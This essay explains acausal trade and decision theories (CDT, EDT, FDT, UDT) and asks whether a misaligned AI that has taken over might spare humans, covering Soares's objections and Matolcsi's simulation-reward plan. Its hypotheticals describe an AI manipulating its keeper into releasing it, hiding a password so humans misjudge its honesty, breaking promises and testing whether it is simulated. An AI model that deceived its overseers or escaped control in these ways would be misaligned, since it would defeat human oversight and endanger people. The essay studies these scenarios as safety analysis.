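# Acausal trade as a source of value for humans after a misaligned AI takeover

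## What acausal trade is, and where it could matter after an AI takeover

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties that cannot affect or communicate with each other, and that may not know for certain that the other exists. Each does something the other wants because it infers that the other does the same for it. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Since 2009, much of the discussion has taken place on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and on related forums. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Acausal trade* calls it "a speculative form of cooperation", which is fair because nobody has observed such a trade and the case for it rests on argument.

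One proposed use of acausal trade concerns a misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. The standard example is the paperclipper, which wants only as many paperclips as possible and could make them from the atoms of Earth. Suppose such an AI has taken over, so that it, rather than humanity, decides what happens to Earth and the resources beyond it. Humans cannot switch it off or hurt it, and they own nothing it could not take, so if it is to leave them anything as part of a bargain, someone else has to give it a reason.

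The other party to the trade would be a paying civilisation, human or alien, that controls its own resources and spends some of them on AIs that spare their makers. It might be a human civilisation in a branch of history where the makers of AI succeeded, or an alien civilisation too far away for any signal to cross. The humans living under the AI take no part in the deal, but the AI is rewarded for sparing them. Any good that comes to them counts as value recovery, which covers anything humans would count as good that still comes about in a future they do not control.

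### A trade between two worlds

Let A and B be agents in worlds that cannot interact. Each can spend 1 unit of its own resources to make something worth 3 units to the other. The table lists A's net result first, then B's.

| | B gives | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A keeps | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose A follows causal decision theory (CDT), the rule of choosing the act with the best effects while holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. A's gift cannot cause B's gift, so A treats B's choice as settled. If B gives, A ends with 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If B keeps, A ends with −1 by giving and 0 by keeping. Keeping is better by 1 unit either way, so A keeps. B reasons the same way, so both end with 0, when each could have had 2 if both had given.

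Now suppose that A and B are copies of each other, or at least work through the problem by the same steps. Then they will make the same choice, so only two cells of the table are possible. Giving leads to 2 and keeping to 0. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the same case with money. Twins who reason identically, in separate rooms, receive $1,000,000 each if they cooperate and $1,000 each if they defect. Twins who follow CDT defect, so they receive $1,000 each.

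Most cases lie between perfect copies and strangers. Write p for the probability that B gives if A gives, and q for the probability that B gives if A keeps. Giving is then worth 3p − 1 to A and keeping is worth 3q, so A should give when p − q is greater than 1/3. With a cost c and a benefit b in place of 1 and 3, the rule is p − q > c/b. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.2, giving is worth 0.8 and keeping 0.6, so A gives. If B gives with probability 0.9 whatever A does, giving is worth 1.7 and keeping 2.7, so A keeps, because B's gift doesn't depend on A's. The dependence condition is the requirement that what one party gives really varies with what the other party does. Uncertainty about whether B exists makes this condition harder to meet. If A thinks B has an even chance of existing, then p − q, calculated assuming B exists, has to exceed 2/3.

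The simplest possible link between two agents that cannot interact is similarity. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "superrationality" for the reasoning of players who expect others in the same position to reach the same conclusion. The LessWrong wiki article *Acausal trade* retells his example, in which twenty players who cannot communicate are each offered a billion dollars, but the prize is paid only if exactly one of them asks for it. If they all ask or all refrain, nobody gets anything. The best rule for everyone to follow is to ask with a probability of one in twenty. Players who reason alike and follow this rule can still act differently, and exactly one of them asks about 38% of the time.

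Agents can also be linked by inspecting each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes two programs, both of a type called FairBot, running on separate computers in separate rooms. Each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Neither program causally affects the other, but one cannot cooperate while the other defects, because that would contradict the proof. Acausal trade in its general form relies on this kind of link or on looser prediction, so the partners need not resemble each other or want the same things.

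The gain in the example came from turning 1 unit into 3. As in ordinary trade, this is possible because the parties have different goods and want different goods. *Acausal trade* gives a toy example with two agents, one that needs mostly time to reach its goals and one that needs mostly space. An agent that needs time but is in a world with plenty of space can do little there for itself and a great deal for the other. Each therefore does best, averaged over the worlds it might be in, by being the kind of agent that serves the other when its surroundings favour the other. The article adds that the weaker side must be able to do something the stronger side values enough to trade for, which is also true of trade in general.

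The obvious objection is that either agent could cheat. A could let B commit itself and then keep its own unit, since there is no court, no reputation to lose and no second round. The standard reply is that B responds to its prediction of what A finally does, and a good prediction includes any last-minute change of mind. This reply holds only to the extent that B can predict A accurately. In *Acausal Trade*, Armstrong also distinguishes a copy in the next room from a copy in another universe. An agent will meet the copy in the next room afterwards, so ordinary consequences can still influence its choice, whereas cooperation with a copy in another universe has to rest on prediction alone.

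### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

Whether an agent would trade in this way depends on its decision rule. Philosophers compare such rules using Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take both or only the opaque one. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

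Let a be the predictor's accuracy, the same for either choice. Going by the odds that the predictor guessed right, taking one box is worth a × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth (1 − a) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxing is better when 2a − 1 > 0.001, or when a is above 50.05%. At the 99% accuracy that Yudkowsky and Soares assume, the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. The threshold is so low because the large prize is a thousand times the small one. The same inequality applies to the trade, with p = a and q = 1 − a. If the trade has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, accuracy must be above two-thirds for the trade to be worth making. If the benefit is only 1.1, accuracy must be above 95%.

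A CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, so whatever chance x the agent gives to the box being full, it expects $1,000 more from two-boxing than from one-boxing. In the trade, a CDT agent sets p equal to q whenever its act cannot cause the other party's act, so no benefit is large enough to justify trading. The same agent would sign a binding promise to one-box if offered one before the prediction, because the promise would cause the predictor to fill the box.

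Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about the world. An EDT agent one-boxes because doing so is strong evidence that the box is full, and it gives to its twin because giving is evidence that the twin will give too. According to Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2023), both EDT and CDT look for the act with the best distribution over outcomes, but CDT also requires holding fixed the things outside one's control. Critics of EDT raise the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and fatal cancer. Refraining from smoking would be evidence that one lacks the lesion but would protect nobody, yet a simple EDT agent refrains. Some refined versions of EDT recommend smoking, though these also recommend taking both boxes. Evidential cooperation in large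 worlds (ECL) extends EDT's reasoning to helping the values of distant agents, because one's own choice is evidence that similar agents choose likewise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) provides a game-theoretic model of ECL.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs or someone predicts it. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, although neither affects the other. An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because a predictor that models the agent contains something like a second calculator. It smokes in the smoking lesion problem because the lesion doesn't model anyone. FDT belongs to a wider family called logical decision theory (LDT).

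Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the rule to follow the policy that looked best before one learned which situation one is in. In Newcomb's problem it agrees with FDT and takes one box. It differs most plainly from CDT and EDT in a puzzle where a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the puzzle in March 2009, a few months before *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) first described what became UDT. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but after tails, paying only loses $100. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that CDT and EDT agents would see the value of agreeing beforehand but would still refuse to pay after tails. A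 UDT agent pays because that policy looked best before the toss. An AI that knows it has already taken over is in roughly the same position as the agent after tails.

Defenders of two-boxing are not persuaded by one-boxers' winnings, because they think Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. They say one can rig a puzzle to reward any rule, even picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for the choice itself, however the agent arrives at it, so an agent of any school can collect the million by predictably taking one box. That seems right about the puzzle, but it does not show that FDT is a finished theory. *On Functional Decision Theory* is a referee report on their paper, which the journal rejected. The referee, a philosopher, published the report to explain why the account gains little traction among academics and why he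 thinks it is wrong. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* emphasizes that an FDT agent has to compare its options by asking what else would be true if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and that it is unclear whether such questions about impossible worlds have answers.

No one knows which of these rules a future AI would follow, and it may follow none of them cleanly. One version of the proposal depends less on which rule the AI follows. A civilisation offering the trade could run a rewarding simulation, in which the AI receives real resources if it spares the simulated humans. Even a CDT agent that cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation has a causal reason to spare the humans around it, because doing so would bring about the reward if it is in one.

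### Three other hopes

People who expect some value to survive a takeover often have reasons other than acausal trade. One is that the AI might care about humans a little. Earth is a tiny part of the reachable universe, which is the matter that a civilisation starting from Earth could get to before cosmic expansion or other civilisations stopped it, so even a faint concern for what humans want might be enough to save the planet. Whether an AI has such a concern depends on how training shapes its goals, and not on whether anyone elsewhere would trade for human survival. The two can still combine. If an AI already values sparing humans at 40% of the resources it would give up to do so, a trading partner needs to make up only the other 60%.

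Another view is that the AI's own flourishing may be valuable, although humans would get nothing from it. If a misaligned AI and its successors are conscious and enjoy getting what they want, a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing no matter whose it is, could count their future as good even if every human were dead. That judgment depends heavily on how readily consciousness arises in complex minds.

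Ordinary trade between humans and AI, the hope most easily confused with acausal trade, requires humans to still have something to withhold. *Max Harms's Shortform* sketches a deal in which developers go slowly enough to keep a 30% chance of stopping the AI, and build one that prefers a 99% chance of half the stars to a 70% chance of all of them. An AI with linear returns, which values each further star as much as the last, would refuse, because the deal gives it 49.5% of the stars on average and the gamble gives it 70%. The deal therefore requires an AI with diminishing returns, which values later stars less than early ones. It also requires humans to have the 30% chance of stopping the AI. A takeover removes that chance, and acausal trade is a proposal for a kind of trade that might still be possible afterwards.

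### The idea's history

Rolf Nelson suggested on the SL4 message board in 2007 that humans could deter a rogue AI by making it doubt whether its world was real. As *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes the plan, Nelson promised that if humanity ended up with a friendly AI, that AI would create a copy of the rogue AI that might have arisen instead, place the copy in a simulation, and switch it off if it destroyed the humans there. A real rogue AI would not know whether it was the copy. Nelson expected success "with low (but non-zero!) probability".

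Nelson also planned to ask the friendly AI in 2050 which promise, made in 2007, would have worked best on the rogue AI, and then to act as though he had made it. Because he would not have announced this promise, the rogue AI could respond to it only by working out what he would do, which makes this part of the plan close to acausal trade. Turchin notes that it could fail if the rogue AI doubts that humans will ever build a friendly AI, that Nelson will have one to consult, or that a friendly AI could model the rogue one.

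Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly describes a related idea called "anthropic capture", in which an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward. Turchin also describes a proposal by Bostrom that doesn't involve simulators. In that proposal, the designers give an AI the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere in the multiverse.

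In 2022 Nate Soares argued against the more hopeful versions of acausal trade. His main reason was that an AI gains nothing by rewarding people who could not tell, when they launched it, whether it would do so. Matolcsi gave the fullest defence in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He proposed that humans who succeed with AI should run simulations of AIs and give real planets to those that spare humans, whereas Nelson's plan had offered the AI only its continued existence. Matolcsi holds that his plan is essentially acausal trade, though easier to think about as a simulation, and he acknowledges that the successful humans would give up planets they could have used themselves. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still describes the approach as unlikely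 to help, because an AI would have many ways to notice the difference between a simulation and reality.

### What the proposal needs

In the takeover case, the AI takes the place of agent A. To spare humans, it must give up C, measured in whatever it values. Let r be the probability it assigns to there being a trading partner who wants humans spared, and B the amount that partner would give in return, in the same units. Given such a partner, let p be the chance that the AI receives B if it spares humans, and q the chance that it receives B if it doesn't. For an AI with linear returns, the trade is worth making when r × (p − q) × B > C. If r is 0.1 and p − q is 0.5, B must be more than twenty times C. A large B can therefore make up for considerable doubt, as long as r and p − q are both above zero. The formula depends on six conditions.

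1. A payer exists. Somewhere there is a civilisation that controls its own resources and can spare some, or at least the AI thinks this likely enough to matter.

2. The payer cares about humans like us. A rich civilisation has many other things to spend on, and nothing obliges it to prefer the survival of a defeated species to more good things at home.

3. The payer can tell what the AI does. It may run the AI in a simulation, reason about its design or predict it in some cruder way, but if it cannot distinguish an AI that spares its makers from one that does not, then p equals q and the AI has nothing to gain.

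4. The AI's choice depends on the payment. The AI has to work out that the offer exists and want what the payer can provide. It also has to choose by a rule that gives weight to a payment it may never see, or else be unsure whether it is inside a rewarding simulation.

5. The price is affordable. What the AI gives up by sparing humans, scaled up for all its doubts, must come to less than the payer is willing to spend.

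6. What the AI delivers is worth having. An AI that honours the bargain might leave a free human society on Earth, or a few stored brain scans that nobody ever runs, and a higher payment improves the result only if the payer can make clear which of these it is paying for.

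## Why an AI would not share with powerless humans for free

*Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (Soares, 2022) argues that a misaligned AI would not leave its makers a few stars simply because it reasoned well. People who know some decision theory have sometimes hoped it would, because an agent that follows LDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with its twin, which can make it look generally cooperative. But an LDT agent cooperates only when cooperating gets it more of what it wants. When the partner has already acted or is out of reach, that happens only if the dependence condition is met. Humans who build a misaligned AI by accident, or because they cannot stop themselves, would have built it whatever it later did to them. The AI therefore gains nothing by leaving them anything, and a paperclipper would end up with fewer paperclips if it did.

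### The cooperate-rock

Soares makes the point with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, regardless of what an LDT agent will do, and lets the agent take either or both. The agent takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. In the original problem, the agent takes just one box only because the predictor would have left that box empty if it expected the agent to take both.

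Suppose A trades with a cooperate-rock, which is a rock with the word "cooperate" on it. The terms are the same as earlier, so A can give up 1 unit, and what it receives is worth 3. The rock gives regardless of what A does, so p equals q and an LDT agent keeps its unit, just as a CDT agent would. The same is true however much the rock gives. If it gave A a thousand units, A would end with 999 by giving and 1,000 by keeping.

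### The paperclipper in a box

Before a takeover, humans control something a misaligned AI wants, because they decide whether to release it. Soares imagines a paperclipper in a locked box and a human with the key, who offers to open the box if the AI will hand over half of the reachable universe. Soares expects the AI would hack or manipulate the human into opening it for nothing, or an organisation worried about its competitors would release the AI anyway. He sets both possibilities aside because he thinks the bargain would fail even if neither happened.

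The human cannot read the AI's mind well, let alone the mind it will have once it has become far more intelligent. But it looks like an LDT agent, so the human gives it an even chance of handing over the half of the universe it promised. That makes release worth a quarter of the universe on average, which seems better than waiting for some other developer's AI, so the human releases it. Much later, when the AI is due to hand over the human's half, it concludes that the human would have released it even if it had been going to cheat, because the human was relying on features that honest and treacherous AIs share. Cheating therefore gets the AI twice as many paperclips, and it loses nothing by doing so.

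Let p be the probability that the human releases the AI if it will keep its promise, q the probability that the human releases it if it will break its promise, and s the share of the universe it has promised. For an AI with linear returns, keeping the promise is worth p × (1 − s) and breaking it is worth q, so the AI should keep it when s is less than (p − q)/p. To get half the universe, the human must be more than twice as likely to release an AI that will keep its promise as one that will break it. If p is 0.9, q must be below 0.45. If the human can only guess whether the AI will keep its promise, p equals q, and the AI has no reason to give up even a tiny share.

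An AI with no other option would have a reason to make its mind easy to read, but a stronger reason to make the human believe, wrongly, that they had read it. Soares describes how it might do this without harming its dealings with others. The AI hides a password (in his example, "potato") in an obscure part of its mind and cooperates only with those who understand it well enough to find the password. An alien superintelligence would find it and get an honest partner. Humans would see a mostly familiar mind with a few parts they didn't understand, decide that the odds were good enough, and lose everything.

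Yudkowsky and Soares still held this view in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book. They imagine a lab whose AI wants a deal because a reckless competitor is two months away from building a second AI that would destroy them all. The lab and its AI would both gain, and the AI might be able to bind itself to the deal. But the lab cannot tell whether the AI has done so, is lying, or is wrong about what it will want once it is a superintelligence.

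They compare the lab to someone buying a used car for $8,000. The car is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so buying it makes sense if the chance that it works is above 80%. Perhaps nine in ten of the cars on the lot do work. But a clever salesman first finds out whether the buyer can tell a good car from a bad one, and brings out a broken one if not. The buyer therefore can't rely on the 90% figure for the whole lot to judge whether the car on offer works.

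The AI might also keep its word for its own sake, as humans sometimes do when they have nothing more to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans do this because a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than a sense of when their reputation was at stake. They doubt that training would produce the same distaste in an AI. They allow that weaker AIs may keep deals, but point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at the age of four. This prediction about how training shapes AIs is less certain than the argument about the locked box. An AI that kept a strong attachment to its promises might keep its side of a deal even though the human had only been guessing that it would.

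### Verifying the promise

Soares thinks that humans who learned to read the AI's mind well enough to bargain with it would no longer need the bargain. They would have to establish that the AI's distant future self will keep its side, and that what it delivers will be good for them, which raises the separate difficulty of saying what humans want. "Does good things for humans" is a simpler property for a mind to have than "does good things for humans because of a bargain", so anyone who could check for the second property could also check for the first, and could build an AI that has it.

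He adds that such humans could get better terms than half the universe. They could store the paperclipper on a disk and refuse to run it again unless it wrote code they could read for a new AI that would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humanity would want on reflection. If it refused, they could try another AI. One commenter on Soares's post replies that the AIs could hold out for a larger share. Suppose a lab might create any of a thousand AIs with equal probability. Each can expect a millionth of the universe if all of them would settle for 0.1%, but one part in 2,000, or 500 times as much, if all of them would insist on half and the lab gave in. This may well increase the share humans would have to give up, but it doesn't affect the claim about verification.

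Soares is unsure whether humans could understand an alien mind this well without already knowing how to build an aligned one, but he thinks they probably couldn't. One reason to doubt this is that recognising something is often easier than making it. A lab that could recognise an aligned AI would still have to keep trying until it happened to build one, whereas a misaligned AI that wanted to escape confinement would be working to make itself trustworthy. Even if Soares is wrong, that only helps humans who can still keep the AI confined.

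Competition weakens even those humans' bargaining position. The same commenter imagines that the AI in the box wants paperclips, and that another developer is about to release one that wants staples. The humans offer the paperclipper half the universe, but the second AI may agree to fill three-quarters of it with paperclips if the paperclipper refuses the humans' terms, stays in its box and lets the second AI take over. The humans can therefore offer only their AI's head start. If that is six months, an AI expanding at nearly the speed of light gains about half a light-year in every direction, or between one and two parts in 10 billion of the volume of a region 10 billion light-years in radius. The commenter guesses that the head start might still be worth one to ten galaxies, provided that the box is perfect, nobody can manipulate the humans, and they can read the AI's mind if it lets them.

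### Seventy-five coin tosses

Half the universe might be too large a share to request. Soares estimates that a star system is about one part in 10^24 of the reachable universe, so an AI that had promised one should keep its promise if (p − q)/p, which measures how much the humans' decision depended on the AI's honesty, is above 10^−24. It seems that the decision must have depended on honesty at least that much, because humans inspecting an AI can learn something about whether it is honest, and probabilities as low as 10^−24 rarely come up in ordinary life.

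Soares replies that the AI can look at what these particular humans did instead of relying on what humans are like in general. Suppose it begins with even odds on whether their decision depended on what it would later do. Each piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the decision did not depend on this halves the odds that it did, which is as informative as one coin toss. He says that the AI would need "75ish independent coin tosses worth of evidence". In fact, 75 halvings reach about one in 4 × 10^22, and it takes 80 to reach one in 10^24, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

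A single observation that is a million times likelier on one hypothesis than on the other provides as much evidence as about 20 coin tosses. The AI could read the lab's records to see which tests the humans ran, notice that they never found the password, and scan their brains. Soares imagines an AI prepared to use about a star's worth of resources to study humans. Using that much to avoid giving up one star would be pointless, but studying a few brains and a few servers full of records should take far less.

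Soares agrees that humans looking over many possible AIs would be more likely to approve the aligned ones. He distinguishes this from a similar probability that matters to a particular paperclipper, that the humans would have treated this same code differently if it had been going to share with them. Questions like this one, about impossible worlds, trouble critics of FDT, and Soares concedes in a footnote that LDT still lacks an account of them.

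The weakest point is the assumption that the evidence is independent. If the AI has made a basic mistake about its world, all of its evidence could be misleading at once, and another hundred observations of the same sort wouldn't help. It might reasonably assign a one-in-a-trillion probability to mistakes of this kind. But this doubt helps humans only if the AI also thinks that, if it is mistaken, sparing them would serve its goals best. For example, the AI might suspect that it is in a simulation, but Soares asks why the simulators would reward kindness to humans rather than success at the AI's own goals, or filling the universe with molecular corkscrews.

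### Opponents who punish exploitation

Soares allows an exception when enough of the other agents that an AI expects to deal with will cooperate with it only if it also cooperates with cooperate-rocks. Suppose that 10% of the other agents are cooperate-rocks, and that the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a cooperate-rock. With the earlier payoffs, an LDT agent that gives to everyone gets 2 from each encounter. One that keeps its unit when it meets a rock gets 3 from each rock and nothing from anyone else, or 0.3 on average. Exploiting rocks would be better only if they made up more than two-thirds of the population.

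An agent may also be generous because it can't tell its opponents apart. Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, discusses a case proposed by Wei Dai in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play a one-off prisoner's dilemma without seeing each other's code. The LDT agents have to cooperate with everyone to avoid accidentally defecting against each other, and the CDT agent exploits them all. With the same payoffs as before, the CDT agent gets 3 per game and the LDT agents average 1.97. Humans couldn't benefit in this way from an AI that had taken over their planet, because it would know whom it was dealing with.

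Soares doubts that punishers, agents that refuse to trade with an AI that exploits unconditional cooperators, are common enough. He weighs agents by how many paperclips they could offer, not by their number. Humans who would give away half the universe whatever the AI does are a very rich "cooperate-rock", and he doubts that all the aliens together would offer the AI as much for not robbing them. If the AI has to give up only one star to spare humans, the aliens would need to offer something like 10^24 times less than a whole universe. But Soares also expects few minds to object on principle to exploiting a cooperate-rock, and this reason applies however little the AI has to give up. Any minds that do object are in effect rewarding the AI for sparing humans, by trading with it only if it does.

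Another commenter hopes that a fully worked-out UDT might tell an agent to choose its policy as if it did not yet know which agent it would be. An AI that reasoned as if it might have been one of the humans would have a reason to provide for them. The commenter adds that the idea could be crazy, and someone else points out that an AI doesn't need to reason this way to take over the world. Its designers would probably have to build in the disposition, which is closer to solving alignment than to surviving a misaligned takeover.

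### Dai and Yudkowsky on what earlier writing implied

Dai, whose 2009 post led to UDT, suggested in the comments on Soares's post that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the mistake the post corrects. About fifteen years earlier, Dai had argued that intelligence can be a handicap, because others expect clever players to defect in rounds nobody else will see and so refuse to cooperate with them. Yudkowsky had replied that clever players would foresee this and make cooperation the clever choice in private rounds too. Dai took this to imply that a human and an LDT agent could cooperate in a one-off dilemma. Humans would cooperate by building a misaligned AI, and the AI would cooperate by treating them well.

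Yudkowsky replied that he doubted he had called such agents friendly, as opposed to good at coordinating with each other "(and not so with us)". He said the less clever players he'd had in mind could still simulate their opponents faithfully, and that he had not realised the discussion was about humans. Dai then quoted an old comment in which Yudkowsky discussed a game against Dai himself.

Dai seems to be right about the history. But in the same comment, Yudkowsky had warned that a human who fails to work out what such an agent would do will suffer for it, because the human's action then doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Dai had written that clever players should defect against anyone who can't simulate them. Both had therefore accepted the premise that Soares relies on. They disagreed about how well a human can predict such an agent, and as Dai remembers it, Yudkowsky used to be too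 optimistic about this. Dai ended by calling the dispute a historical footnote.

### Greenblatt on small shares

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that Soares had refuted the wrong claim. He agrees that decision theory gives an AI no reason to hand over a large part of the universe. He cares about a different claim, that a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want, and he thinks the post does not refute it. He adds that such an AI might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict and then offer most of the others a choice between being frozen and dying.

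Even a trillionth of the reachable universe is a trillion star systems, if one star system is one part in 10^24. A human with a key would need a far more sensitive release decision to bargain for that than for one star, so Greenblatt's figures cannot come from a bargain with the people who let the AI out. He points instead to the last part of the post, where Soares considers whether someone else might pay. Soares grants that aliens with plenty of matter and little use for more might make paperclips in exchange for a few spared species, but he thinks they would probably have better things to buy. Greenblatt reads this as close to an admission that a small share is plausible. That reading is fair, although Soares never says how likely he thinks such a purchase is.

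In the 2025 supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a superintelligence won't give up resources "even in small quantities" to keep a promise to humans. This sounds stricter, but Greenblatt's claim doesn't depend on the AI having made any promises to humans.

### Humans whom the AI still needs

Humans would be in a much stronger position if the AI depended on their work. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models this case using the economics of bandits and autocrats. The AI in the model gives no weight to human welfare but wants zinc that humans own to make paperclips. The paper then removes the humans' protections one at a time.

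If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys its zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move their production to a rival AI's territory, the local AI takes only part of their zinc so that they stay. If they can neither punish theft nor leave, a patient AI taxes them, because people who have lost everything produce less. Suppose that plunder yields 10 units in the first year and 2 in every later year, while taxation yields 6 every year. Taxation is better for the AI if it values each year's zinc more than half as much as the previous year's. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient.

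In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to deal with the humans, and they produce just enough to live on unless it pays them in advance. If leaving them alone is worth 3 to the AI and a completed trade is worth 5, the AI will pay in advance as long as waiting for delivery reduces the trade's value by no more than 40%. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if the humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is also short-sighted.

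In this example, the AI's incentive to share is causal. It gets less if it treats humans badly because they then produce less, so it doesn't need to predict anything across universes. But this only works if the AI wants what humans produce more than the land, energy and atoms they use. If the AI's own machines would yield 7 a year after it took everything, plunder would beat a tax of 6 in every year, and the AI would choose it however patient it was.

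Thompson expects the AI to want human zinc because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. An AI might prefer to design spacecraft while humans mine. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* explains why this may not protect anyone. An AI that could make 500 cat videos with the energy a human spends on one would rather have the energy, so it would trade only if something already stopped it from taking what it wants. Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to sunlight in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Humans would have to turn their share of sunlight into more of what the AI values than the AI could. Thompson's model may fit a period when a misaligned AI still relies on human mines and factories, but that reliance would end once it could build its own.

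### Who is left to pay

After a takeover, humans have nothing to offer the AI or withhold from it. If they are the trading partner, B is zero in the condition r × (p − q) × B > C, so the AI will not share with them even if C is very small. B can be positive only if another civilisation would give the AI something in return. Soares accepts this, writing that the influence of friendly aliens depends on how many paperclips they would give. He thinks that an AI might store scans of human brains in case it later meets a buyer. He objects only to calling this a trade between humans and the AI, since the humans would be relying on the compassion of strangers.

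His coin-toss argument is also much weaker against a payer of this kind. The AI can examine the records and brains of the people who released it, but it cannot examine a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal. It has to estimate from general reasoning how likely it is that someone out there would pay for human survival. That reasoning might well give a low probability, but it is hard to see how it could provide 80 independent reasons to halve it.

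## Payment by human civilisations that kept control of their AI

Another human civilisation has the most obvious reason to pay for human survival. People who solved alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals match its makers', might eventually control much of their reachable universe, and some of them would remember fearing that AI would kill their families. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi proposes that these people run simulations of AI takeovers and use a small share of their resources to reward the misaligned AIs that spare their makers.

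### How the offer works

The successful civilisation simulates many societies that are about to build powerful AI. Each simulation has to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over its world and hasn't yet built anything much cleverer than itself. If computer simulations weren't convincing enough, the civilisation could set aside physical planets, let life evolve on them under a sky of fake stars, and watch them through tiny robots. Matolcsi doubts this would be necessary.

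When a misaligned AI takes over one of these worlds, the simulators watch what it does next. To earn the reward, it must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must then change its own code so that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans, and so that the humans can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may interfere only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out. Making this change reliably would be hard, because the AI would in effect have to solve the alignment problem for its own successors, so the simulators let it take as long as it needs.

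The AI has to bind itself before it becomes intelligent or well informed enough to expect to find out whether it is in a simulation. If it starts investigating first, it fails, even if it has not hurt anyone.

The simulators then check whether the AI has bound itself. If it has, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets, which it can use as it likes as long as it doesn't torture anyone. If it hasn't, they give it at most a server to run on.

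An AI that had taken over the real Earth could not tell whether it was one of these simulated AIs. It could spare the humans, change its own code so that it would keep sparing them, and then take the rest of the universe. As it expanded, it would become more confident that its world was real, because few simulators would simulate so much space, but by then it would already have bound itself to spare the humans.

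Matolcsi says he wrote the post mainly for such an AI to read. He thinks the post is evidence that civilisations like ours make such plans before they know whether they will solve alignment, and that some of those that succeed will carry them out.

### When sparing humans pays

Suppose the AI is a paperclipper with linear returns, and that it counts only real paperclips. Let q be its credence that it is in a rewarding simulation, R the reward, and C what it gives up by sparing humans if its world is real. The table shows its gain or loss compared with taking everything.

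| | In a rewarding simulation (probability q) | In the real world (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Spares the humans | +R | −C |
| Takes everything | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an AI has credence q that it is in a simulation where it will be rewarded with R for sparing the humans, and that sparing them outside a simulation means giving up C. The AI gains on average by sparing them when qR is greater than (1 − q)C, or equivalently when q is above C/(R + C). If R is 10 planets and C is 1 planet, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. At a credence of 50%, the AI would gain 4.5 planets on average by sparing the humans. At 5%, it would lose 0.45 of a planet on average, so it would take everything. Raising the reward to 99 planets would lower the threshold to 1%.

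The cost appears only in the right-hand column because a simulated Earth contains no matter that the AI could turn into real paperclips. The dependence condition holds by design, since the simulators pay an AI if and only if it passes.

The value of q depends on how often humans succeed and how many simulations they run. Let w be the branch weight of the histories in which humans solve alignment, and suppose a misaligned AI takes over in all the others. Let N be the number of rewarding simulations each successful civilisation runs. If the AI counts every instance of its situation equally within a branch, then q = wN/(wN + 1 − w). With w at 10% and N at 1, q is 10%, just above the threshold for a ten-planet reward. With N at 10, q is about 53%.

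Substituting this value of q into the condition gives wNR > (1 − w)C. The number of simulations and the size of the reward matter only through their product, so a paperclipper with linear returns should respond the same way to one simulation that gives it ten million planets as to a million that give it ten each. An AI that chooses a policy for all its copies gets the same inequality without considering which copy it is. Matolcsi accepts this but would still run many simulations, because a less sophisticated AI might care mainly about how likely it is to be in one, and he expects running them to use few resources compared with the rewards.

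He also admits that simple counting may not be valid if the universe is infinite, in which case the AI would need another way to weigh real worlds against simulated ones. If simulations counted for less, the successful civilisation could use its physical planets with fake skies instead, and it is hard to see why life on those should count for less than life on Earth.

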